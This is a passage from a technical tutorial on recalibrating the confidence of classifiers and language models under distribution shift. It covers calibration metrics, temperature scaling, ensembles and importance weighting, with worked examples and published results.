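# Recalibrating classifiers and language models after distribution shift with little target data

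## What calibration means and why it belongs to a distribution

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as patients into "ill" and "healthy". It usually gives a confidence with each answer, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Language models do this too, for instance when they pick an option in a multiple-choice test or grade another model's work. Recalibration adjusts these probabilities, without retraining the model, to match how often the model is right. The adjustment works well on data that resemble the data used to fit it. It can fail when the data change (distribution shift), and there are often few or no examples with known correct answers from the new setting to refit it on.

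### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers to which it gives confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the true answer and P̂ the confidence. The probability on the left is an average over some distribution of inputs and true answers, and this is easy to overlook. Swap in another distribution and the same model, with the same numbers attached to the same inputs, may no longer meet the condition. As Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift*, point out, calibration is a property of the distribution as well as of the classifier.

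A neural network's confidence comes from its logits, the raw scores it computes for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The largest of these is the confidence. For a language model, one can either use the probability of the answer's token or ask the model to write its confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on three models and found them about equally well calibrated, though the written numbers were often slightly better.

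*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" differently, to mean whether a model is more confident on the questions it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. This depends only on how the model ranks its answers by confidence, and a model can rank them perfectly while every probability it gives is far too high.

### Measuring the error

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

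ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Take ten predictions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.5.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.10. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.7, so the two errors cancel in the average but not in the ECE. They would also cancel in the ECE if all ten predictions were in one bin, so the ECE depends on the number of bins.

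If the model instead gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.7, and the same seven were correct, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note more generally in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that always predicting the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome, is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

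The Brier score and log loss do not have this flaw. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss is the mean of −ln p for correct answers and −ln(1 − p) for wrong ones. Lower is better on both. On the ten predictions above, the first model has a Brier score of 0.13 and a log loss of 0.40, while the constant guess has 0.21 and 0.61, so the first model does better on both measures despite its worse ECE.

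The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, which means that the expected score is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If an answer is correct with probability r and the model gives p, the expected Brier score is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = r. Log loss is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily and has no upper limit. A wrong answer given with probability 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6, and one given with probability 0.999 has a log loss of 6.9.

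A constant guess is also a good baseline. Someone who picks at random among four options and always claims 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Five scored worse than this baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

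### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one positive number, T, before the softmax:

new confidence = largest entry of softmax(z / T),

where z is the list of logits. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards each other and lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The top class stays on top, so accuracy does not change. For a yes-or-no task with a single score s, such as a judge's probability that an answer is correct, the formula becomes

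g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T),

where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) and σ, the logistic curve, is its inverse. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so temperature scaling on its own could not repair the lower row of the table, where answers at 0.5 were right only 40% of the time.

Platt scaling adds an intercept and can move that point:

g(s) = σ(a × logit(s) + b).

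Both methods fit their parameters by minimizing log loss on labeled data held out from training. Isotonic regression replaces the fixed curve with a non-decreasing step function that minimizes squared error.

Temperature scaling, the simplest method, works well when the data distribution stays the same. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%. A far more flexible method, which fits a full matrix to the logits, overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Overfitting is a greater risk when labels are scarcer still. Such a high starting error is less typical now than it was in 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image models at the time were among the best calibrated.

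Recalibrating scores with a strictly increasing function g does not make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The order of the scores stays the same, because g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂. AUROC, the standard measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it cannot change on any data. Good ranking on new data is therefore no evidence that the probabilities are still calibrated. The single-score formulas above are strictly increasing for any T > 0 and any a > 0. Isotonic regression, however, can create ties on its flat steps, and with three or more classes, temperature scaling keeps each input's top class but can reorder confidences between inputs.

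### Source, target and three kinds of shift

Guo and colleagues state as their main assumption that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Without this assumption, we have to distinguish the source data, used to fit the model and its correction, from the target data, on which the model is now used. The target can differ from the source in three basic ways.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the chance of each label given the input stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that learned from photographs and then meets cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labelled a cat, but calibration can break because one confidence level covers many kinds of input. Suppose that among pictures with confidence 0.8, the model is right on 90% of photographs and 60% of cartoons. If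 there are two photographs for every cartoon, it is right 80% of the time, which matches its confidence. If there are two cartoons for every photograph, it is right only 70% of the time, even though its accuracy on each kind of picture is unchanged.

Across six sets of questions, Michael and colleagues found that eleven language models had an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. They also built a test that varies only the difficulty. The model guesses a person's age at death from sex and current age, then gives the probability that the guess falls within a certain number of years. With a margin of one year, average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. So whether these models count as overconfident depends on the proportion of hard questions, and a correction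 fitted on the hard ones would lower confidence on the easy ones, where it is already too low. Difficulty had a much weaker effect in the five reasoning models than in the six ordinary chat models.

Under label shift, by contrast, class frequencies change while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August and then used during an outbreak. Pneumonia causes the same symptoms as before, but more of the people with a cough now have it. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, Bayes' rule turns a correct probability of 0.50 into 0.79, so a model that still gives 0.50 underestimates the risk.

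Conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift, is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, a clinic might lower the blood-pressure reading at which it diagnoses hypertension. The patients and their readings are the same, but some who counted as healthy now count as ill. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats this kind of threshold change as a standard case and concludes that handling it will require further learning, possibly from new labeled examples.

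Real changes often mix the three, and the names describe assumptions more than they describe datasets.

### What a deployer may know about the target

Sometimes the deployer has no target data because the model is about to be used in a new setting. All the evidence then comes from the source, or from several earlier settings if available.

More often, unlabeled inputs are available. A hospital has plenty of scans before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses, and it can easily run the model on them. This shows how the inputs and the model's scores have changed, but not how often the model is right.

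A deployer may be able to get a few labels but not thousands. Luo and colleagues describe hospitals that each have only a handful of patients with an unusual condition. In other cases, labels become available after the prediction without anyone having to collect them. For example, someone who forecasts tomorrow's share price learns the answer tomorrow. They can keep correcting the model while it is in use, although each correction relies on past data.

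### Why unlabeled data are never enough on their own

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), an audit of language models that judge other models' answers, gives a short proof that no amount of unlabeled data can make up for the missing labels.

Suppose every target input is identical and receives the same score. A quarter of the judged answers are correct in world A, and three quarters are correct in world B. A recalibration method is given the same labeled source data and the same unlabeled target data in both worlds, so it must return the same probability q in both. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in world A and |q − 3/4| in world B. For any q, these errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Choosing q = 1/2 minimizes the larger error and gives an error of exactly 1/4 in both worlds.

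More unlabeled data would not help, because they cannot be used to distinguish the worlds. The same argument works for rates other than 1/4 and 3/4. With rates of 0 and 1, it gives an error of at least 1/2.

A method therefore needs an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. If the shift is purely covariate and the same input also occurred in the source, the source labels reveal its true rate. But the unlabeled data cannot show which assumption is right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the related problem of estimating accuracy on the target, where the same source data and unlabeled target data imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift.

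Covariate shift and label shift can imply different probabilities from the same unlabeled data. Suppose half the patients in the source are ill, and 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy have a cough. Then half of all patients cough, and 80% of those who cough are ill. In the target, 65% of patients cough. Under covariate shift, 80% of those who cough are still ill. Under label shift, the ill and the healthy each cough at the same rate as before, so the extra coughing must come from extra illness. In that case, 75% of all patients and 92% of those who cough are now ill. Both assumptions fit the unlabeled data, so a deployer has to choose between them using other information, such as knowing that there is an outbreak.

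Every method therefore needs either an assumption or labels. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) assumes label shift, as its title suggests, so its estimate is only as good as that assumption. In the two-world example, sixteen labels would usually be enough to tell the worlds apart. They would show about four correct answers in world A and about twelve in world B, and the chance of seeing eight or more in world A is below 3%.

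The proof concerns the worst case, so a method with no guarantee may still help most of the time. Experiments are needed to show whether it does and how often real shifts resemble worlds A and B.

### The share recovered

Experiments on recalibration use different models, data and error measures, so their raw numbers are hard to compare. One way to put them on a common scale is to ask how much of the avoidable error a method removes. The ceiling is the target-label oracle: the same recalibration method fitted on plentiful labels from the target, which a deployer would not normally have. Then

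share recovered = (source-fitted error − method's error) / (source-fitted error − oracle's error).

Suppose a correction fitted on the source has an ECE of 0.20 on the target, the oracle has 0.04, and a new method has 0.10. The new method reduces ECE by 0.10 out of a possible 0.16, a share of about 63%. A share of zero means the method does no better than the source-fitted correction, and a negative share means it does worse.

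When the source-fitted correction is already close to the oracle, small differences in error produce large percentages. If their errors are 0.05 and 0.04, a method with an error of 0.06 has a share of −100%. The share can also exceed 100%, because the oracle usually minimizes log loss and may not have the lowest ECE. A method's average share can be high even if it does damage in some settings, so it also matters how often the method does harm.

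The share recovered is calculated from published tables, and researchers seldom report it. It can't be calculated for a paper that has no target-label oracle, such as Afrin and Shihab's audit, where the target-fitted corrections use only sixteen labels each.

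## Temperature scaling under image corruption and altered advertising data

The easiest option without target data is to fit a temperature on source data and keep using it after the shift. Any method that uses target data has to calibrate better than this to be useful. Because the temperature is a single number, we can work out exactly which properties of the source data determine it and when it stops being correct.

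### How a fitted temperature goes wrong

Suppose a two-class model makes every prediction with a logit margin of 4, meaning the logit of the chosen class is 4 higher than that of the other class. Its raw confidence is then σ(4) = 0.98. If the model is right on 90% of source examples, temperature scaling chooses the T for which σ(4/T) = 0.90, so T = 4 / logit(0.90) = 1.82.

Suppose the target is harder and accuracy falls to 0.70, but the margins stay at 4. The scaled confidence is still 0.90, because neither the margin nor T has changed. Lowering it to 0.70 would require T = 4 / logit(0.70) = 4.72. The old temperature is still better than none, since the confidence without scaling is 0.98.

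Labels from the target would be enough to find the new T, but a single temperature may not be enough to fix calibration. Suppose accuracy stays at 0.90 on half of the target and falls to 0.50 on the other half, again with every margin at 4. Overall accuracy is 0.70, so the best T is 4.72, which gives a confidence of 0.70 everywhere. The ECE is zero because this confidence is right on average, but it is 0.20 too low in the first half and 0.20 too high in the second. The expected Brier score is 0.21, whereas setting the confidence in each half to that half's accuracy would achieve 0.17. No temperature can do that, because inputs with the same logits always get the same confidence. Calibration within groups needs other methods, which a later section on multicalibration covers.

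Real margins vary, so the general condition is a little more complicated. Let mᵢ be the margin of source prediction i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The derivative of its log loss with respect to 1/T is mᵢ(σ(mᵢ/T) − cᵢ). At the minimum these derivatives add up to zero, so the fitted T satisfies

Σ mᵢ σ(mᵢ/T) = Σ mᵢ cᵢ.

So T depends only on how margins are distributed in the source and how accuracy there varies with the margin. With more than two classes, T must make the average logit of the true class equal the average logit under the scaled probabilities.

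Some shifts therefore do not harm calibration. If accuracy at every margin m is exactly σ(m/T), the condition holds at each margin, and so for any mix of margins. A blurred photograph might have a smaller margin and a correspondingly lower chance of being classified correctly, in which case the old T is still right. The old T becomes wrong when accuracy falls by more than the smaller margins account for.

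Scaling can also be worse than doing nothing, for example when the model is underconfident on the source and T is therefore below 1. Suppose the margin is 2, the raw confidence is 0.88 and source accuracy is 0.95. Scaling raises the confidence to 0.95. If target accuracy is 0.80, the calibration error is 0.15 with scaling and 0.08 without it. A T above 1 does harm when the target is easier than the source.

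The values of cᵢ depend on how people labeled the source, which matters when they disagree about the answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted on a single label per example with temperatures fitted on the full distribution of human answers. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, fitting on the full distribution gave a higher temperature, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Some of this difference may be due to ordinary input shift, because the language examples came from a collection of unusually ambiguous ones.

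### The 2019 benchmark

To measure how much this matters in practice, Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They then applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to the test photographs at five intensities each, making 80 corrupted versions of each test set with the labels unchanged.

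They also used 37 million records from the advertising company Criteo. The task is to use 13 numerical and 26 categorical features to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement. In this kind of data, categories appear and disappear over time. The researchers imitated this by giving each categorical value a fixed probability of being replaced with a random one. A higher probability meant a stronger shift.

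They compared the raw network with temperature scaling fitted on clean held-out data, with an ensemble of ten networks, and with several approximations to Bayesian inference. Of these approximations, dropout had the lowest median ECE on all three datasets. Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each pass and averages the predictions of many passes. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE across the shifted versions of each dataset.

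| Data | Raw | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 |
| ImageNet | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Criteo | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |

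On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.049. But on the worst quarter of the corrupted sets, the ECE was still 0.180 or more, compared with 0.110 or more for the ensemble. Scaling helped less on ImageNet, where its median ECE was more than twice the ensemble's.

On Criteo, all three quartiles were worse with scaling than with no correction. The median log loss also rose, from 0.788 to 0.829, so the harm isn't an artefact of binning. This may have happened because the temperature was slightly below 1, which would have raised the confidence of a model that the random categories had already made overconfident.

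Under shift, source-fitted scaling beat the raw network at every quartile on both sets of photographs, though its error was higher than on clean data. On Criteo, it did worse than the raw network.

The quartiles don't show how many of the 80 corruptions scaling made worse, because the corruption at the upper quartile may differ between methods. The benchmark also has no target-label oracle, so we can't calculate the share recovered or tell how much of the remaining error comes from a wrong T and how much would remain even with the best single T.

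### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting values. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs, so the average stays confident, but they often disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the average confidence. If seven out of ten networks predict one class and three predict the other, each with a confidence of 0.98, the average for the majority's class is only 0.69.

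This lowers confidence on some inputs and leaves it unchanged on others, even if each network has the same margin on every input. In the example with two halves, an ensemble could separate the halves if its members disagreed more on the harder half.

The advantage of ensembles doesn't seem to come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network and found no improvement in calibration under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the storage and ten times the compute to train and run, but five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

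Averaging networks can't correct a mistake they all make. On Criteo, the ensemble's median ECE was no better than the raw network's, although its log loss was much lower (0.552 against 0.788). Ovadia and colleagues also tested the methods on DNA sequences, some from classes of bacteria that were not in the training data. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

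### Newer image models

The networks in the 2019 benchmark are small and old. Many current models are pre-trained on much larger collections of images, which can make them better calibrated under shift. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small pre-trained vision transformer whose raw ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 0.055, compared with 0.226 for a 50-layer network without pre-training. The advantage did not carry over to every kind of shift, and the transformer's ECE was 0.163 on tissue scans from a different hospital.

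Temperature scaling still loses much of its effect on newer models when images are corrupted. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), a study of large pre-trained image models, found that recalibration worked well on clean images and at the two mildest levels of corruption. The benefit shrank quickly at higher levels, and under severe corruption recalibration made some models' calibration worse. The performance of more flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, also declined relative to temperature scaling as corruption increased. This makes sense, since a flexible curve fits the source data more closely but has no more information about the target. Even under severe shift, the newer models had lower ECE after recalibration than the older ones.

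*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports similar results for corrupted CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression often improved on the raw model, but both did much worse under severe corruption, especially random noise. The paper's proposed method had lower ECE at every corruption level, though its error also rose steadily with intensity.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling gave no benefit on satellite images under strong simulated cloud. Average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pre-trained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models. Ensembles helped only partially. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, which tends to become less certain far from its training data, roughly halved ECE under severe shift but increased it on clear images. These experiments kept the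 pre-trained networks frozen, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

Zhang and colleagues' results for the 50-layer network show most clearly that temperature scaling is less effective on corrupted images. On clean CIFAR-10, scaling reduced ECE from 0.042 to 0.011. On the corrupted images, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption and five intensities, it reduced ECE by only a third, from 0.226 to 0.152, which is about 14 times the ECE on clean images after scaling.

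Their results on naturally occurring shifts look much better. Scaling reduced ECE from 0.122 to 0.062 on tissue scans from other hospitals, from 0.150 to 0.036 on wildlife photographs from other cameras, and from 0.419 to 0.057 on satellite images from other times and regions. But the validation data may not have been typical source data. On the wildlife photographs, the models in one set of comparisons were right on about 60–64% of the validation images and 72–77% of the test images. Fitting the temperature on images harder than the target avoids the usual problem of overconfidence on a target harder than the validation data. A later section covers methods that deliberately fit a correction on varied or simulated shifts.

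### Calibrating during training

Another option is to train the model to be less overconfident. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. These methods need no target data, but they require access to the training process.

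Zhang and colleagues propose frequency-aware gradient rectification (FGR), a method designed specifically for distribution shift. It removes fine detail from 5% of the training images in each round, so that the network relies more on shapes and less on textures that may change. This filtering alone made the network underconfident on clean images, so FGR also uses a second loss that measures calibration on the unfiltered images. If a training step would make that loss worse, FGR removes the part of the step responsible. To a first approximation, this keeps calibration on the source data from getting worse.

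A version of FGR that takes less compute retrains only the last layer of a trained network. Its ECE was 0.071 on corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 0.152 for ordinary training with temperature scaling, and 0.099 on corrupted CIFAR-100, compared with 0.141. The benchmark probably overstates the method's benefit a little, because the filter works like JPEG compression, which is one of the 15 corruptions in the test.

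FGR was much less effective when the shift went beyond fine detail. In a test with four styles of picture, such as clip art and photographs, the models learned from three styles and classified the fourth. FGR alone had an ECE of 0.204, worse than the 0.151 for ordinary training with scaling. Adding scaling to FGR lowered its ECE to 0.139. Results for other training methods varied even more. AugMix, which trains on randomly altered images, did well on the corrupted photographs, but on the tissue scans its ECE was 0.170, compared with 0.122 for ordinary training.

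Adding temperature scaling to a model that is already calibrated by training can lower or raise its expected calibration error (ECE). Zhang and colleagues report results for the 50-layer network with seven training methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which gives 14 combinations of method and dataset. Scaling lowered ECE in eight of them, raised it in five and made no difference in one. Most of the increases were tiny, and the largest was 0.015, for label smoothing. Scaling lowered ECE a lot for ordinary training on both datasets.

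Some of the largest failures in the same paper were not caused by shift. For one network on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.258 to 0.362 on corrupted images. It also raised ECE from 0.083 to 0.150 on clean images, so the temperature was bad even without shift.

### Fine-tuned language models

Language models have the same problem when the set of questions changes. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from school science, medicine and other subjects. All four had undergone preference training, which teaches a model to give answers people like and often makes it overconfident.

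The researchers also propose a training method, CALM. It fine-tunes the model to answer correctly while adjusting the training loss to make its predictions on held-out questions less concentrated. For the out-of-domain test, they trained the model with CALM on general instructions instead of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the ECE of each approach.

| Model | No correction | Temperature, out of domain | Temperature, in domain | CALM, out of domain | Accuracy before and after CALM |
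|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 | 66.8% → 64.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 44.7% → 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 | 59.7% → 59.0% |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 59.8% → 51.6% |

Out of domain, temperature scaling made two of the four models worse. It helped Mistral a little, and on OLMo 2 it did almost as well as a temperature fitted in domain. A deployer could not have predicted from the source results which of these outcomes to expect. Temperatures fitted in domain brought every model below 0.06, which shows that correcting with a single number was mostly adequate here.

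If we treat the in-domain temperature as the target-label oracle, CALM recovered about 64% of the gap on Llama-3.1, 87% on Vicuna and 88% on Mistral. On OLMo 2 there was almost no gap, and CALM did worse than the out-of-domain temperature. Accuracy fell by eight percentage points on Mistral, and Llama-3.1's average accuracy on five other benchmarks fell by almost six points. Results for Mistral and Llama-3.1 also varied considerably between training runs.

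Training for calibration can also make it worse. An earlier method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, raised Vicuna's out-of-domain ECE from 0.058 to 0.175. When labels from the target domain were available, temperature scaling beat CALM on all four models without changing their answers. These models are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that models are often better calibrated early in fine-tuning than at the end. Their method saves an early version of the model and penalizes later versions for moving too far from its predictions. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on easy school science questions, then tested it on common-sense questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, ECE rose from 0.065 on the science questions to 0.254 on the common-sense ones. With their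 method, it rose from 0.017 to 0.125. The method therefore roughly halved ECE on the common-sense questions, but ECE there was still more than seven times as high as on the science questions. They did not include temperature scaling among their baselines, so it is unclear how much of the improvement could have come from fitting a single number.

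## Importance weighting in image domain adaptation

A temperature fitted on source data depends on the source's mix of easy and hard inputs. If that mix changes and the deployer has unlabeled target images, one remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Under the right conditions, labeled source data can then replace labeled target data.

### The weighting identity

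Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the source and q(x) its probability in the target. Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss on input x with label y, for instance the log loss at some temperature. The average loss on the target is

Σ q(x) P(y | x) ℓ(x, y),

summed over all inputs and labels. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

Σ p(x) P(y | x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × ℓ(x, y).

The expected target loss is an average over the source, with each example weighted by the density ratio w(x) = q(x) / p(x). With enough source labels, the temperature that minimizes the weighted source loss is therefore the one the target-label oracle would find.

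The derivation requires that the shift be covariate, so that P(y | x) stays the same, and that every input that occurs in the target also occur in the source. Without the second condition, p(x) would be zero for some target inputs, and no source label would carry information about them. As *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) points out, the weights under covariate shift depend only on the input distributions, so unlabeled data are enough to estimate them.

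Suppose 90% of source inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and a model is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Its source accuracy is 91.5%. In the target, half the inputs are easy and half are hard, so accuracy falls to 77.5%. The importance weights are 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for easy inputs and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for hard ones. With these weights, each group makes up half of the source, so the weighted source accuracy matches the target accuracy. If every prediction has a logit margin of 4, weighting raises the fitted temperature from 1.68 to the correct target value of 3.23.

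### What weighting costs

Among 100 labels from this source, about ten belong to hard inputs, and those ten now carry half of the total weight. A few unusual labels among them can move the result a long way. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels whose average would vary as much from sample to sample as the weighted average does, assuming that all the labels are equally noisy. Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 278, so the effective sample size of the 100 labels is 100² / 278 ≈ 36.

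The effective sample size falls steeply as the source and target distributions move apart. If only 1% of source inputs were hard, the weights would be 0.51 for easy inputs and 50 for hard ones, and 100 labels would have an effective sample size of about four.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for photographs, but the method needs only their ratio, and an ordinary classifier can estimate it. The classifier, often called a discriminator, learns to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives input x a probability h(x) of coming from the target, Bayes' rule implies that

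w(x) = h(x) / (1 − h(x)).

In the example, hard inputs make up 10 of every 100 source inputs and 50 of every 100 target inputs. A good discriminator gives a hard input a 50/60 probability of coming from the target, which the formula converts to a weight of 5. If the source and target sets differ in size, the ratio must be multiplied by the number of source inputs divided by the number of target inputs.

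When the discriminator is confident, a tiny error in its probability can change a weight tenfold, because a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and 0.999 gives 999. Many methods therefore clip the weights, which caps the largest ones. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), for instance, clips weights to the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. Another option is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this power as a trade-off between correcting the shift and inflating the variance. The table applies both options to the 100 labels from the example.

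| Weights | Easy | Hard | Estimated target accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.915 | 100 |
| Square root | 0.75 | 2.24 | 0.863 | 80 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 0.850 | 72 |
| Full | 0.56 | 5 | 0.775 | 36 |

Clipping at 2 doubles the effective sample size, but the estimate then captures only about half of the fall in accuracy. The best threshold depends on how accurate the weights are and how many labels are available. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that most existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that it is known exactly, which means much of the theory does not address this problem.

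### Weighting on matched features

Raw images from different domains, such as photographs and clip art, almost never satisfy the overlap condition. Researchers therefore compare images by their features, the numbers that a network computes in its later layers. Unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a network on labeled source images and unlabeled target images, can make these features overlap more. A common version trains the network to produce features from which a discriminator cannot tell source images from target images. The usual purpose is higher accuracy on the target.

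Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combined this idea with weighting. Their method starts from a trained classifier and has four steps:

1. Train extra layers on top of the classifier's features, so that source and target become hard to tell apart.
2. Train a new discriminator on the resulting features and calibrate it with temperature scaling.
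3. Convert its probabilities into weights.
4. Fit the temperature for the confidence scores by minimizing the weighted squared error on held-out source labels.

They also proved an upper bound on the target calibration error. The bound includes the discriminator's avoidable squared error multiplied by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. Even for U = 5 this factor is 1,296, so the guarantee is weak unless the discriminator is nearly perfect.

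The experiments used three digit datasets (MNIST and USPS, which are handwritten, and SVHN, which shows house numbers) and Office-31, which has pictures of 31 kinds of office objects from Amazon's website, a webcam and a DSLR camera. The table gives the average ECE over ten runs for five of the shifts.

| Source → target | Raw | Source temperature | Weights only | Weights and matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
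| USPS → MNIST | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

The full method beat the source temperature on all five shifts. Weights alone helped greatly on USPS → MNIST but made calibration worse on two other shifts. On DSLR → Amazon, where the source temperature nearly doubled the raw error, matching features without weights had already lowered ECE to 0.214, so adding weights contributed almost nothing.

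The results were also unstable. On MNIST → SVHN, the full method's ECE had a standard deviation of 0.056 between runs on the same data. Park and colleagues traced this to the discriminator. Few MNIST digits resemble house numbers, so most weights were close to zero and the fit depended on a handful of examples whose weights changed a lot from run to run. The experiments included no target-label oracle, so we can't calculate the share recovered.

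### Known weights and estimated weights

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, tested the identity separately from the estimation of weights. They mixed pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in different proportions, for example 1:4 in the source and 4:1 in the target, so the correct weights were known to be 4 for the first class and 0.25 for the second. Strictly speaking, this is label shift, but there is little doubt about the class of a clear photograph, so the probability of each label given the image barely changes.

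With these weights, temperature scaling worked almost as well as it did with the oracle temperature. Averaged over four pairs, ECE was 0.072 with the source temperature, 0.018 with the weighted one and 0.017 with the oracle, so weighting closed about 98% of the gap. Adding noise to the weights shrank the advantage, and enough noise made the result worse than no calibration. Weighting could also do worse than ordinary source calibration when there were very few validation examples.

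For real shifts they had to estimate the weights, using a small neural network as the discriminator on the adapted features. They rescaled the weights to a fixed total and did not clip them. The main test was Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in 65 classes and four styles (artwork, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs), giving twelve source-target pairs. They applied the weights to both temperature scaling and a multi-class form of Platt scaling that can change the model's predicted class.

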